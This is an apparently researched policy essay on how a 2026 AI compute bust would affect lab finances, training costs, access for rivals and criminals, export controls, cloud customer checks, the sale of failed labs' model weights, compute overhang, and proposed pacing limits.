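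Anthropic probably gave up more immediate revenue in April 2026, when it kept its new model Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because of its hacking ability and let only selected organisations use it, to secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, which supports the stated reason. Two months later Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction on Mythos Preview came in a quarter when Anthropic made an operating profit and could not get enough chips to meet demand, and holding back a model costs less when the chips can earn money running another one.

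### Whether a glut would help the labs

A glut could relieve the labs somewhat, because computing is their largest cost. About half of Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter of 2026, $5.0 billion out of $9.9 billion, was for short-term capacity. If that capacity had cost half as much, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.9 billion that quarter instead of a loss of $567 million.

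This advantage will shrink as the long contracts begin. The $70.7 billion due in the year after September comes to about $17.7 billion a quarter, nearly twice what Anthropic spent on all its computing in the third quarter. Anthropic signed most of these contracts during a shortage. Its minimum payments to Google and Amazon are set in dollars, so it would owe the same amount even if those companies cut their prices. It might get more computing for the money, but that would be worth little if it already had too few customers.

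A simple example shows how much the long contracts matter. A hypothetical lab takes in $100 billion a year and spends $60 billion on computing and $35 billion on everything else, leaving a profit of $5 billion. Then a demand bust halves the price of computing power, and competitors' price cuts reduce the lab's revenue by a quarter.

| Share of computing bought at fixed prices | Computing bill after the bust | Profit or loss |
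|---|---|---|
| None | $30 billion | $10 billion profit |
| Half | $45 billion | $5 billion loss |
| 90 per cent | $57 billion | $17 billion loss |

If *f* is the share of the lab's computing bought at fixed prices, its profit in billions of dollars is 10 − 30*f*. The lab is better off than before the bust only if that share is less than a sixth, and it loses money if the share is above a third. Both limits would be higher if revenue fell less. If revenue fell by only 10 per cent, the lab would stay profitable with up to about five-sixths of its computing at fixed prices. Its profit therefore depends as much on how far competitors cut their prices as on its contracts.

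Spare capacity could also help safety directly. A lab with chips it has already paid for could run more tests on each model at almost no extra cost. It would still need staff and time, though, and a lab short of cash might have neither.

If OpenAI could get out of projects its suppliers had not finished, it would probably gain more from a glut than Anthropic would. A newcomer that had signed no contracts in 2026 would gain the most, since it could rent at the lower price from the first day.

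## Who would use cheap computing power

A newcomer not locked into contracts at the old prices would gain the most from a fall in the price of renting computing power. Whether that is dangerous depends on who the newcomer is and what had held it back. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how AI spreads as gradual improvements in chips and methods make computing cheaper, and the model also applies to a sudden fall in price.

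### How cheaper computing spreads AI

In the model, a developer spends *i* dollars and gets *b = h(i)* operations, where *h* depends on the price and speed of chips. Those operations produce an AI model with performance *p = a(b)*, where *a* depends on the quality of the training methods. Chips and training methods both improve over time. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

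Cheaper computing lets more developers reach a given level of performance (the access effect). It also buys more performance for a given budget (the performance effect), so the developers who spend most move further ahead. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover a dangerous ability first and that others will reach it later. In the meantime, the leaders can use their stronger models for defence, for example to find software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. This helps less once extra performance stops being useful, because smaller developers then catch up. It may not help at all in fields such as biology, where attack could be much easier than defence.

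A bust would change *h*. If the rent of an H100 fell from $2.74 an hour in October to the $0.88 that the new owner of a bankrupt cluster might need to charge, each dollar would buy 3.1 times as many operations. This change is modest by the standards of AI. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023. At that pace, ordinary progress would take a little over five months to cut costs by as much as the bust. His estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, so other abilities may get cheaper at a different rate.

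The simplest version of the model assumes everyone keeps spending the same amount and pays the same price. In a demand bust, labs with long contracts would still pay the old prices, and their investors might cut their budgets. The access effect would therefore arrive immediately, while the performance effect would be weaker than usual for some of the leaders. Companies with plenty of cash would be the exception. Transformer points out that they could buy computing power for cents on the dollar and speed up their research, though a crash might still slow the whole field if it scared off other investors.

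A credit bust would not make access cheaper, and it could slow the leading AI developers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combines OpenAI's spending forecasts with a model of how progress depends on computing power. In its illustration, a slowdown in computing power delays AI that succeeds half the time at month-long software tasks from 2029 to 2033. Both dates assume that, without the slowdown, the length of task AI can handle would have kept doubling every seven months. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, so the dates are probably too late, but a shortage of money could still cause a delay.

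### What a training run would cost

The computing cost of a training run is the number of GPU-hours it takes times the hourly rent for a GPU. The number of GPU-hours is the run's total operations divided by the useful operations one chip performs in an hour. A run of 10²⁵ operations on chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second takes about 6.9 million GPU-hours. The table shows the same calculation for larger runs. The sizes of GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates by Epoch AI, and the last row uses an outsider's estimate from the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*.

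| Training run | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | $19 million | $6 million |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 14.6 million | $40 million | $13 million |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 347 million | $950 million | $306 million |
| A leading model of 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 903 million | $2.5 billion | $0.8 billion |

The leading labs probably pay less than the last row suggests. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that 200,000 H100s could perform the same number of operations in three months. It assumes a less precise number format that roughly doubles the chip's speed, which would halve the cost. Even so, the $6 million run would use less than a hundredth of the operations in a 2026 frontier run.

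The $6 million could also be too low, because the example assumes that the chips do about 40 per cent of the work they could do in theory. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent for the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower connections. At 15 per cent, the run would cost $51 million before the bust and $16 million after it.

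A bigger omission is the work before the final run, such as experiments, failed attempts and models that a lab never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research spending on computing in 2024. At two smaller Chinese labs, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. At those shares, the example model's whole computing bill would be $84 million to $198 million at October's rent and $27 million to $64 million at $0.88. Staff and data would cost extra, and cheaper chips would not reduce those costs much.

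The developer would also need many chips at once. A cluster of 20,000 could finish the run in about two weeks, but 1,000 chips would take more than nine months. Chips scattered among small buyers would therefore be much less useful for training large models than the same chips in one place.

### Rival labs

Price is a real obstacle for a lab that already knows how to train models. MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. MiniMax rents all its research computing. If rents fell to $0.88, its $141 million would buy what $439 million buys at October's rent. That is still less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent in 2024, but a large gain for a lab of that size. These accounts show what a smaller competitor can afford. They aren't evidence that either company is careless,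 but a lab with a thin safety programme would gain just as much from lower rents.

Smaller labs can also avoid some of the expense by copying. They read published research, hear what worked elsewhere, and distill stronger models by training on their answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 13 million exchanges. A bust that slowed the leading labs would leave these smaller labs less to copy.

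In the rough economic model in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a country six months behind the leader initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas and 19 per cent from its own research. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so 3.1 times as much computing power would make the follower's own research about 1.8 times as fast but speed up its total progress by only about 14 per cent at first. Matching the leader's computing power would matter far more. A follower that did so would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if the leader stopped. Gan chose these numbers to fit a scenario rather than measuring them, and the model describes countries, but it suggests that cheap rents alone would not quickly close a large gap.

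There is also little sign that falling rents after 2023 brought a rush of new competitors. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. They came from 12 developers, all large companies or very well-funded start-ups, including OpenAI, Google, ByteDance, Huawei, the French company Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The largest training run on the list grew about 22-fold, from GPT-4 to Grok-3, far more than lower rents could explain. Investors were putting a lot of money into AI in those years, though, and the search would have missed any model that its developer kept secret. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, so more developers will reach each level even without a bust.

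### Small developers with open-weight models

A developer who adapts an open-weight model doesn't need to pay for the original training. If the job takes eight H100s for a week, it would cost about $3,700 at October's rental price and $1,200 at $0.88 per GPU-hour. Most firms would hardly notice that saving next to one engineer's salary. The developer is more likely to be held back by a lack of good data or of staff who know how to use it, as operators of China's idle data centres found when they tried to do this kind of work.

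Pilz and colleagues expect the range of uses to widen when small groups and individuals get access to strong models, because these users have broader interests than companies do. Most of those uses would be harmless. Someone could also train an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests, but that is already affordable, so a bust would do little to encourage it.

A bust might reduce the supply of new open-weight models. The companies that give them away have to pay for training, and investors may stop funding a lab that earns little from its best product. Models that people had already downloaded would stay in use.

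### Criminal groups

A criminal group is more likely to run a model than to train one, because running one takes far fewer chips. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang*, a post by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 GPUs to train but could run on about eight. Eight H100s cost about $16,000 a month at October's rent and would cost $5,100 at $0.88 per GPU-hour. An organised fraud ring could afford to start at either price.

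The price of computing could determine how much fraud a criminal group attempts. Suppose an automated scam spends 10 cents on computing for each conversation and takes $50 from one victim in every thousand. It brings in an average of 5 cents a conversation, so it loses money. At $0.88 an hour, the same conversation would cost about 3 cents and the scam would make a profit. Cheap computing would therefore help most with crimes that rely on volume. The group would still need a model without effective safeguards and, unless it had a few chips of its own, a cloud company that did not check its customers closely.

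Some of the gravest dangers require little computing power. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, and they worry that similar tools could help people design biological weapons. At the speed in the example above, 10²⁰ operations take 69 GPU-hours and cost $190 at October's rent. A fall to $61 would make no practical difference. Would-be attackers mainly lack data, laboratory skill and materials, which is why the paper also discusses screening orders for DNA.

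### Export controls and rented chips

Export controls are the main obstacle for companies and militaries in the countries they target. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China, and it has changed the list of restricted chips several times. The controls apply to used chips as well as new ones, and to chips re-exported from a third country. A lender that seized a cluster of restricted chips in the United States would therefore need a licence to sell it to a buyer in China.

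A glut would make smuggling more tempting. In the worked example of a default, the first owner paid $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server's cost, and the buyer paid $10,000. If the best chips remained scarce in China, a smuggler could buy them for $10,000 and sell them there for closer to $40,000. Liquidators selling small lots would also have to check many more buyers, and no registry records where each chip ends up.

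Renting is easier, because controls on exporting a chip don't stop a foreign company from using it over the internet. Chinese labs already rent advanced chips abroad, and if rents collapsed, they would benefit as much as any other customer. A bust would probably weaken export controls most through remote rental.

How much this would matter depends on what the controls achieve now. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that they are unlikely to slow the improvement of training methods in rival countries, and that limits on computing might do so only if set at a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. But better methods still need chips to run on, and China's largest AI companies could not get enough good ones in 2026. Cheap rentals abroad would relieve that shortage even if they did not improve Chinese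 training methods.

### Whether a strained cloud would check its customers

US sanctions bar American cloud companies from serving listed people or organisations, so the companies have a legal reason to know who is paying them. Beyond that, they have largely set their own rules about customers, and they sometimes turn people away. Amazon's cloud business, for example, cut off the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Pilz and colleagues argued in 2023 that the large clouds should do much more to identify customers and watch for suspicious activity. They also noted that such checks were practical because a few companies probably owned a large share of all AI chips.

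A glut would make it more expensive for cloud providers to refuse a customer. During a shortage, a provider that turns one customer away can rent the same chips to another, but in a glut the chips would stay idle. Suppose a customer the provider has doubts about wants 1,000 chips for a month at $0.88 per chip per hour, and running them costs $0.50 per chip per hour. The provider would give up about $277,000 by refusing. The customer might also offer to pay in advance, which a company struggling to make its next interest payment would find hard to resist.

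There is no direct evidence that clouds behave this way. The studies of airlines and factories suggest that a shortage of money makes firms somewhat less careful. Customer checks, like maintenance, are easy to cut because nobody notices at first. But most large customers are easy to identify, and lenders prefer tenants they recognise. In a credit bust, even a nearly bankrupt cloud could be selective about its customers, with its chips fully booked.

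Who could use the chips would also depend on who owned them after the bust. If hyperscalers bought the failed neoclouds, customer checks might become stricter, because hyperscalers have other business to protect and large legal departments. Checks would probably become looser if the chips went in small lots to dozens of little-known companies in several countries.

### What a failed lab leaves behind

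A failed AI lab's most sensitive asset would be its models' weights, the trained parameters needed to run them, which are easier to move than chips. In an American bankruptcy, the lab could sell the weights to pay its creditors, with a judge's approval. The government could block a foreign buyer on national security grounds, as its agencies threatened to do with Global Crossing. That objection would not apply to an American buyer, even one with poor safety practices.

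The sale of 23andMe, a genetic-testing company that went bankrupt in March 2025, shows how a court might handle sensitive data. The company, which held information on about 15 million customers, first agreed to sell to the drug maker Regeneron for $256 million, then accepted $305 million from a non-profit led by its co-founder. Several states objected, but the judge allowed the sale after the buyer promised to honour the existing privacy policies. American bankruptcy law has special rules for selling personal data, which would cover people's conversations with a chatbot, but it has no obvious equivalent for selling a model that could help someone build a weapon.

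Weights also lose commercial value quickly, because customers soon move to newer models. After a year in bankruptcy court, a lab's best model might be worth little to a buyer but still be useful to a criminal. The lab might then publish it, or an employee might take a copy. Pilz and colleagues warn that governments and well-organised groups may try to steal weights even from healthy companies. A bankrupt company would have fewer people guarding its weights.

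A failed lab's staff would leave for other jobs, taking their knowledge of training models with them. Since the leading labs now publish few details of their methods, Pilz and colleagues think this knowledge spreads mainly when employees change companies. The strongest surviving labs would probably hire most of these people. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, one of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. A wider bust would leave fewer such buyers, and some researchers would probably start small companies of their own, with cheap chips and nobody pressing them to release a product.

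### Compute overhang

Cheap chips could also change how AI progress resumed after a bust. A compute overhang exists when labs could quickly make their systems much more capable with the computing power already available. AI Impacts suggests measuring it by how much larger a training run labs could do if they were willing and allowed to. People usually raise overhang as an objection to pausing AI development, because chips keep improving during a pause. Progress might then jump when the pause ends, leaving researchers and governments less time to react at each stage.

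In February 2023, Sam Altman made a similar argument for building advanced AI soon, saying that moving early would leave less of an overhang. A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Lovely objected in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that this would create the abundance of computing power Altman had warned about. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that cheap, plentiful hardware would let small or poorly funded teams build a superintelligent system. It proposes that large, visible companies spend enough to build one first, but accepts that this might also speed up AI development.

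A comment on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* gives an example in which each new generation of chips does four times as much work for the same money. If three generations appear during a three-year pause, a billion dollars buys 64 times as much computing at the end as it did at the start. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes the same pace, with a lab's computing power doubling every six months. A lab that started a year late could then follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Gan sees this as an opportunity to use the rest for safety research. A real lab might not do so, because the same chips would also let it go faster.

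There are few historical examples of such jumps. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped progress, the key ingredient kept improving, and a burst of rapid progress followed. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, and jet engines developed during and after World War II. Cars that used them broke the record repeatedly between 1963 and 1965, but the record did not quite return to its earlier trend.

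A commenter on that post proposed a stronger example. Naval treaties limited shipbuilding between the world wars, and the American carrier fleet then grew about eightfold during the Second World War. The author replied that the available figures on naval tonnage were unreliable and that the size of a navy mostly reflects how much a country chooses to spend. That objection seems right, since the United States would have built many carriers during the war even without the treaties.

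The post suggests that catch-up is rare because governments seldom lift restrictions completely, investors and skilled workers move elsewhere, and makers of the key ingredient slow down when they lose a major customer. AI Impacts adds that labs learn from each training run, so a lab that skipped several sizes of run would find the next one harder. Neither argument rules out an overhang. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, supports slowing AI development when safety requires it, but still counts overhangs among the ways a slowdown could do harm.

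Spending would probably recover gradually after a bust, because no rule would expire on a fixed date as it would with a ban. Investors and staff would leave, and Nvidia would have less money to develop new chips. But labs and clouds would still have the chips they had already bought, and nobody would forbid their use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power in 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. If a tenth of that became available, it could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about three months.

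The quickest way to speed up research would be for a lab that lost customers to reassign the chips that served them. In Gan's scenario, a lab uses 50 per cent of its computing power to make its models more capable, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers. If a bust halved customer use and the lab moved all the spare capacity to capability research, that research would go about 20 per cent faster. If the capacity went to safety research instead, the lab would gain safety knowledge about 67 per cent faster, because safety research starts from such a small share. These percentages depend on Gan's assumed numbers, but the lab could make either change without buying new chips.

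## Proposals for handling a bust

Suppose a neocloud defaults on a loan secured on 20,000 chips in an American data centre. As in the earlier worked example, the company still owes its lenders $394 million and the best offer for the chips is about $200 million. The lenders want to sell within weeks, because the chips lose value every month. Regulators, judges, chip makers and the lenders could influence who gets the chips and on what terms, but the sale might be over before some of them could act.

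Policy could have done little to prevent the default. MacCarthy argues that the American system has no tools for stopping a cycle of oversupply and contraction, because investors are free to put their money wherever they expect the best return. This is slightly too strong, because he also notes that Texas and New York have halted construction of new AI data centres and that Pennsylvania and Oregon have set limits. Fewer data centres would mean a smaller glut, although builders can move to other states.

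MacCarthy thinks policy can still limit some of the harm, for example to electricity customers. A utility that builds lines and substations for a data centre recovers the cost over many years, so households could end up paying if the data centre closes. Ohio's regulator responded to this problem in July 2025 by making new large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they had ordered, for up to 12 years. A bankrupt neocloud couldn't keep up those payments, so such a rule protects households only if the utility also holds a deposit or a guarantee. MacCarthy also wants Congress to examine liability and insurance for damage done by AI systems. That would matter more after a bust, because labs would have fewer assets to compensate victims.

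### How much time there would be

The lenders could move faster than almost anyone who might want to stop them.

| Step | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders seize the chips and sell them without going to court | Lenders | About 10 days' notice |
| Sale in bankruptcy | Judge | Normally at least 21 days' notice, often two or three months in all |
| Government-financed purchase, at the speed of the General Motors rescue in 2009 | Treasury and judge | 39 days, with the money already available |
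| Full security review of a foreign buyer | CFIUS and the President | Usually up to 105 days |
| Location checks on exported chips, under a bill now in Congress | Commerce Department | Up to a year after the bill becomes law |

### Checking the buyer

CFIUS, the committee that reviewed the sale of Global Crossing, has 45 days to review a foreign purchase and another 45 to investigate it. The President then has 15 days to decide. At the pace of the 2023–2025 fall in H100 rents, the cluster would lose about 11 per cent of its value, or $23 million, over those 105 days. Lenders would therefore take a somewhat lower offer from an American buyer to avoid the wait, so the review would discourage foreign bids even if the committee never blocked one.

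The committee's powers cover purchases of American businesses. A foreign company that took over the site, staff and customer contracts would be buying a business, but one that bought only the servers might not be. Export licensing would then be the main check, but chips going to many countries need no licence. An American buyer would face no security review, even if its record was careless.

Congress could extend the review to anyone buying more than a set number of chips, though lenders could still avoid it by selling in lots just below the limit. To avoid slowing every sale, the government could approve likely buyers in advance, similar to the fast-track process that the Treasury said in 2025 it would build for investors from allied countries.

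### Tracking the chips

Congress was close to passing new chip controls in early December 2026. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill, whose Asian provisions Cooper and Burke (2026) describe in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Congressional leaders then agreed to add three bills on chips. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains that his was the last approval the bills needed. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century.

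The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class to China for at least 18 months. It would make little difference to the sale of a cluster of H100s, because the US government already lets Nvidia sell China the newer H200 case by case.

The Chip Security Act matters more for used chips. It would require a way to check an exported chip's location, such as inspections, statements from the companies involved, or a signal the chip sends in response to a request. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia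 did not respond to requests for comment.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. If the bill became law this month, a neocloud that failed next summer could still sell its chips abroad without meeting the requirement. The text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), applies only to chips that go to a foreign country or change hands inside one, so it would create no record of a sale between two American companies. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, also points out that inspections are only one of about four options, and that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones. An owner who knew when inspectors were coming could move smuggled chips beforehand.

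A register of owners, like the one for aircraft, would cover domestic sales too. Lenders might welcome it, because it would help them value used chips. But neither a register nor a location signal would show who was renting time on the chips.

### Making the new owner check its customers

A rule covering everyone who rents out AI chips would apply to a new owner from the first day, without anyone having to review the sale. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed part of such a rule, which would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model. The department had not finalized the rule when the administration changed a year later.

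Without a general rule, a judge could make customer checks a condition of the sale, much as the buyer of 23andMe had to promise to honour its privacy policies. This would only work for sales that go through a court. Lenders could also write the checks into their loan contracts now, so that anyone who bought the chips from them had to accept the same terms, but they have little reason to do so unless a regulator or a large customer asks.

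Customer checks would cost the lenders far less than the loss they already face. If the checks led the new owner to turn away 5 per cent of its business, an investor who would otherwise have paid $236 million for the cluster would pay about $12 million less. Small lots are again a problem, because a rule for owners of more than 1,000 chips would cover none of the buyers if the lenders sold the cluster in 40 lots of 500. An American rule would also be hard to enforce against a buyer who shipped the chips abroad.

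### Public purchase of the cluster

A government could bid for the chips and give researchers time on them. In the United States the natural operator would be the National Science Foundation, which has offered academics computing time through a pilot programme since 2024. Buying the cluster for $200 million and running it for three years at $0.50 a GPU-hour would cost about $410 million. Renting the same 140 million GPU-hours a year at $1.18 each would cost about $496 million over the same period.

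Buying looks cheaper only if rents stay where they are. If rents kept falling as they did after 2023 until they covered only running costs, three years of renting would cost roughly $300 million. Renting would also leave repairs to the owner. The main reason to buy would be control over who used the chips, which would matter more if careless buyers also wanted the cluster.

Congress would have to approve the money, which it could hardly do within weeks unless it had already set up a fund. If the agency bid too high, it would also be bailing out the lenders with public money. And cheap capacity goes unused without people who know how to run it, as happened at data centres in western China, so the agency would have to hire the neocloud's engineers before they left.

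### Rescue by the state or by Nvidia

The US government would probably need a new law to rescue a single neocloud, and a company with 20,000 chips is too small to get one. General Motors sold its main business to a new government-backed company 39 days after filing for bankruptcy in June 2009, with money from a fund that Congress had created for the banks eight months earlier. That fund has closed, and since 2010 the Federal Reserve has been able to make emergency loans only through broad programmes, and not to insolvent companies.

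A much larger failure might be different. Feeley expects losses to move towards banks, insurers and chip makers, and eventually to "whichever public entity decides a powered campus is too strategic to go dark." President Trump may also be willing to intervene without new legislation. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a steep market fall in November led him to intervene to have Jensen Huang reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive. That was a much smaller step than lending public money, but it suggests that the White House would act in a crash.

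A rescue could carry safety conditions, such as customer checks, access for outside testers and government approval of any later sale. The rescue would also leave the company with more to lose, which in Shavell's model makes the company more careful. But companies try to escape such conditions. In 2009 several large American banks hurried to repay their rescue money, partly to avoid limits on executive pay. If a safety condition ended when the company repaid the government, the company would have a reason to raise money quickly, perhaps by releasing more products. Lenders who expected a rescue would also lend more freely beforehand, which would make the overbuild worse.

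Private guarantees, such as Nvidia's guarantee of OpenAI's leases in Ohio, can work faster because the guarantor has already signed. If OpenAI stopped paying, the landlord could turn to Nvidia, which would then want to find another tenant. A similar guarantee for the failed neocloud might cover the $194 million its lenders would lose in a sale, so they would no longer need to accept the first offer. Nvidia could also block sales of the chips to unknown buyers.

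A guarantor has no obligation to care about safety, though, and would probably prefer whichever tenant bought the most new chips. Feeley also points out that a neocloud's revenue, collateral and customers all weaken at the same time. The same is partly true of Nvidia, which would have to pay on its guarantees just as its own sales fell.

### Agreed limits on the strongest models

Twenty thousand H100s would need about five years to match the estimated size of a leading training run in 2026, so buying that many in one distressed sale would not put a new owner at the frontier. The risk at the frontier comes from the existing labs, which might cut corners under the same financial strain.

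In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how capable their systems may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which sets out the proposal, presents human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each one. The plan does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

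OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, measured before later training. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Labs usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

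Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own figures in reply and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't count the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later in training and can add a lot of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, for example, had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. A limit on loss alone would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each lab also measures loss on its own private code, so the figures can't be compared directly, and a lab could game them.

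Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting how much computing power labs use to make models more capable. Safety work would not count towards the limit, but doubtful cases would, so labs would gain little by relabelling their research. This would suit a glut better than a spending limit. If the price of renting chips fell to a third of its earlier level, a spending limit would let a lab do three times as much research, whereas a limit on computing power would allow no more than before. A lab that had lost customers could use its idle chips for safety research but not to speed up its next model.

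Outsiders would need to see how a lab used its chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this information, along with how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, as its chief executive committed to doing in September.

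### Whether limits would hold when cash is short

Carlsmith thinks mutual restraint can be easier than people assume. In his example, a country puts the chance of human extinction at 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. The country has reason to race if its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, so the country has reason to hold back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together if they trust each other but otherwise settle for hares.

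A lab deciding whether to break a limit may not count the harm to everyone else. Suppose breaking it would earn the lab an extra $2 billion but add a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that destroyed the company. If the lab is worth $300 billion, its owners' expected loss is $3 billion, so it keeps to the limit. If a bust has cut its value to $50 billion, the expected loss is only $0.5 billion, so it breaks the limit even if it expects its rivals to comply. The extra earnings would probably shrink in a bust too, and if they shrank in proportion to the lab's value, the choice would not change. But a lab that must pay a supplier next month would put a high value on immediate cash, so it might still break the limit.

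Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that companies racing for market share and investors' money can police themselves at all. OpenAI's September pause is some evidence that they can, but OpenAI could end it whenever it chose. A buyer could also take a failed lab's models without taking on its commitments, unless the judge attached conditions to the sale. American bankruptcy courts can sell property free of many earlier claims, and a voluntary promise to other labs isn't a claim.

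Competition law is another obstacle, because it generally bars rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse." A glut would strengthen their suspicion, since an agreement to release fewer models could also keep prices up, as the American railways' pools were meant to do.

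A law would avoid the problem by binding a lab whether or not it had money. Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within one country than about agreements between countries, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. In September, though, the Senate had three AI bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

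### A crash as a political opening

Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns for restrictions on AI companies, argues in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025) that a crash would make restrictions easier to win. Ellen expects that executives would be too distracted and short of money to resist them easily, journalists would turn on the executives, and the public would be angry about the waste. Groups including artists, environmentalists and families targeted by deepfakes already have grievances against the industry. Ellen would rather campaign during a crash than wait for an AI system to cause a disaster, when the industry might be powerful enough to carry on anyway.

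Commenters on the essay doubted that the companies would be so weak. One expected a larger firm to absorb a failed lab, as Microsoft might do with OpenAI, and thought people would keep using AI whatever it was called. Another argued that labs can cut training and research at short notice and would benefit from cheap computing power, so the losses would fall mainly on cloud providers. Ellen answered that one prominent failure would make investors drop their commitments across the industry.

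Since then, Anthropic, at least, has become stronger. Ellen's case rested partly on the labs' heavy losses and the threat they faced from cheaper models. That description now fits OpenAI better than Anthropic.

Ellen also concedes that people would ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash. The warnings would look foolish if customers had stopped paying because AI disappointed them. But if the bust came only because lenders were unwilling to wait longer for returns, AI systems would still be solving hard mathematical problems and breaking into computers, and the warnings would be as credible as before.

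Earlier crashes led to laws, but the laws dealt mainly with harm to investors and borrowers. Congress tightened accounting rules about eight months after Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, and reformed banking about 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. By that pattern, an AI crash would produce rules on leases, chip-backed loans and vendor guarantees sooner than rules on testing models. Campaigners for safety rules would probably need a bill ready to attach to the financial one. They would also face a government that was worried about a recession and might not want to burden a struggling industry.

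### Money for safety research

AI labs, philanthropists and governments pay for most safety research, and a crash would directly hurt the labs and philanthropists. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest private donors, were early investors in Anthropic, so some of their wealth would fall with its share price.

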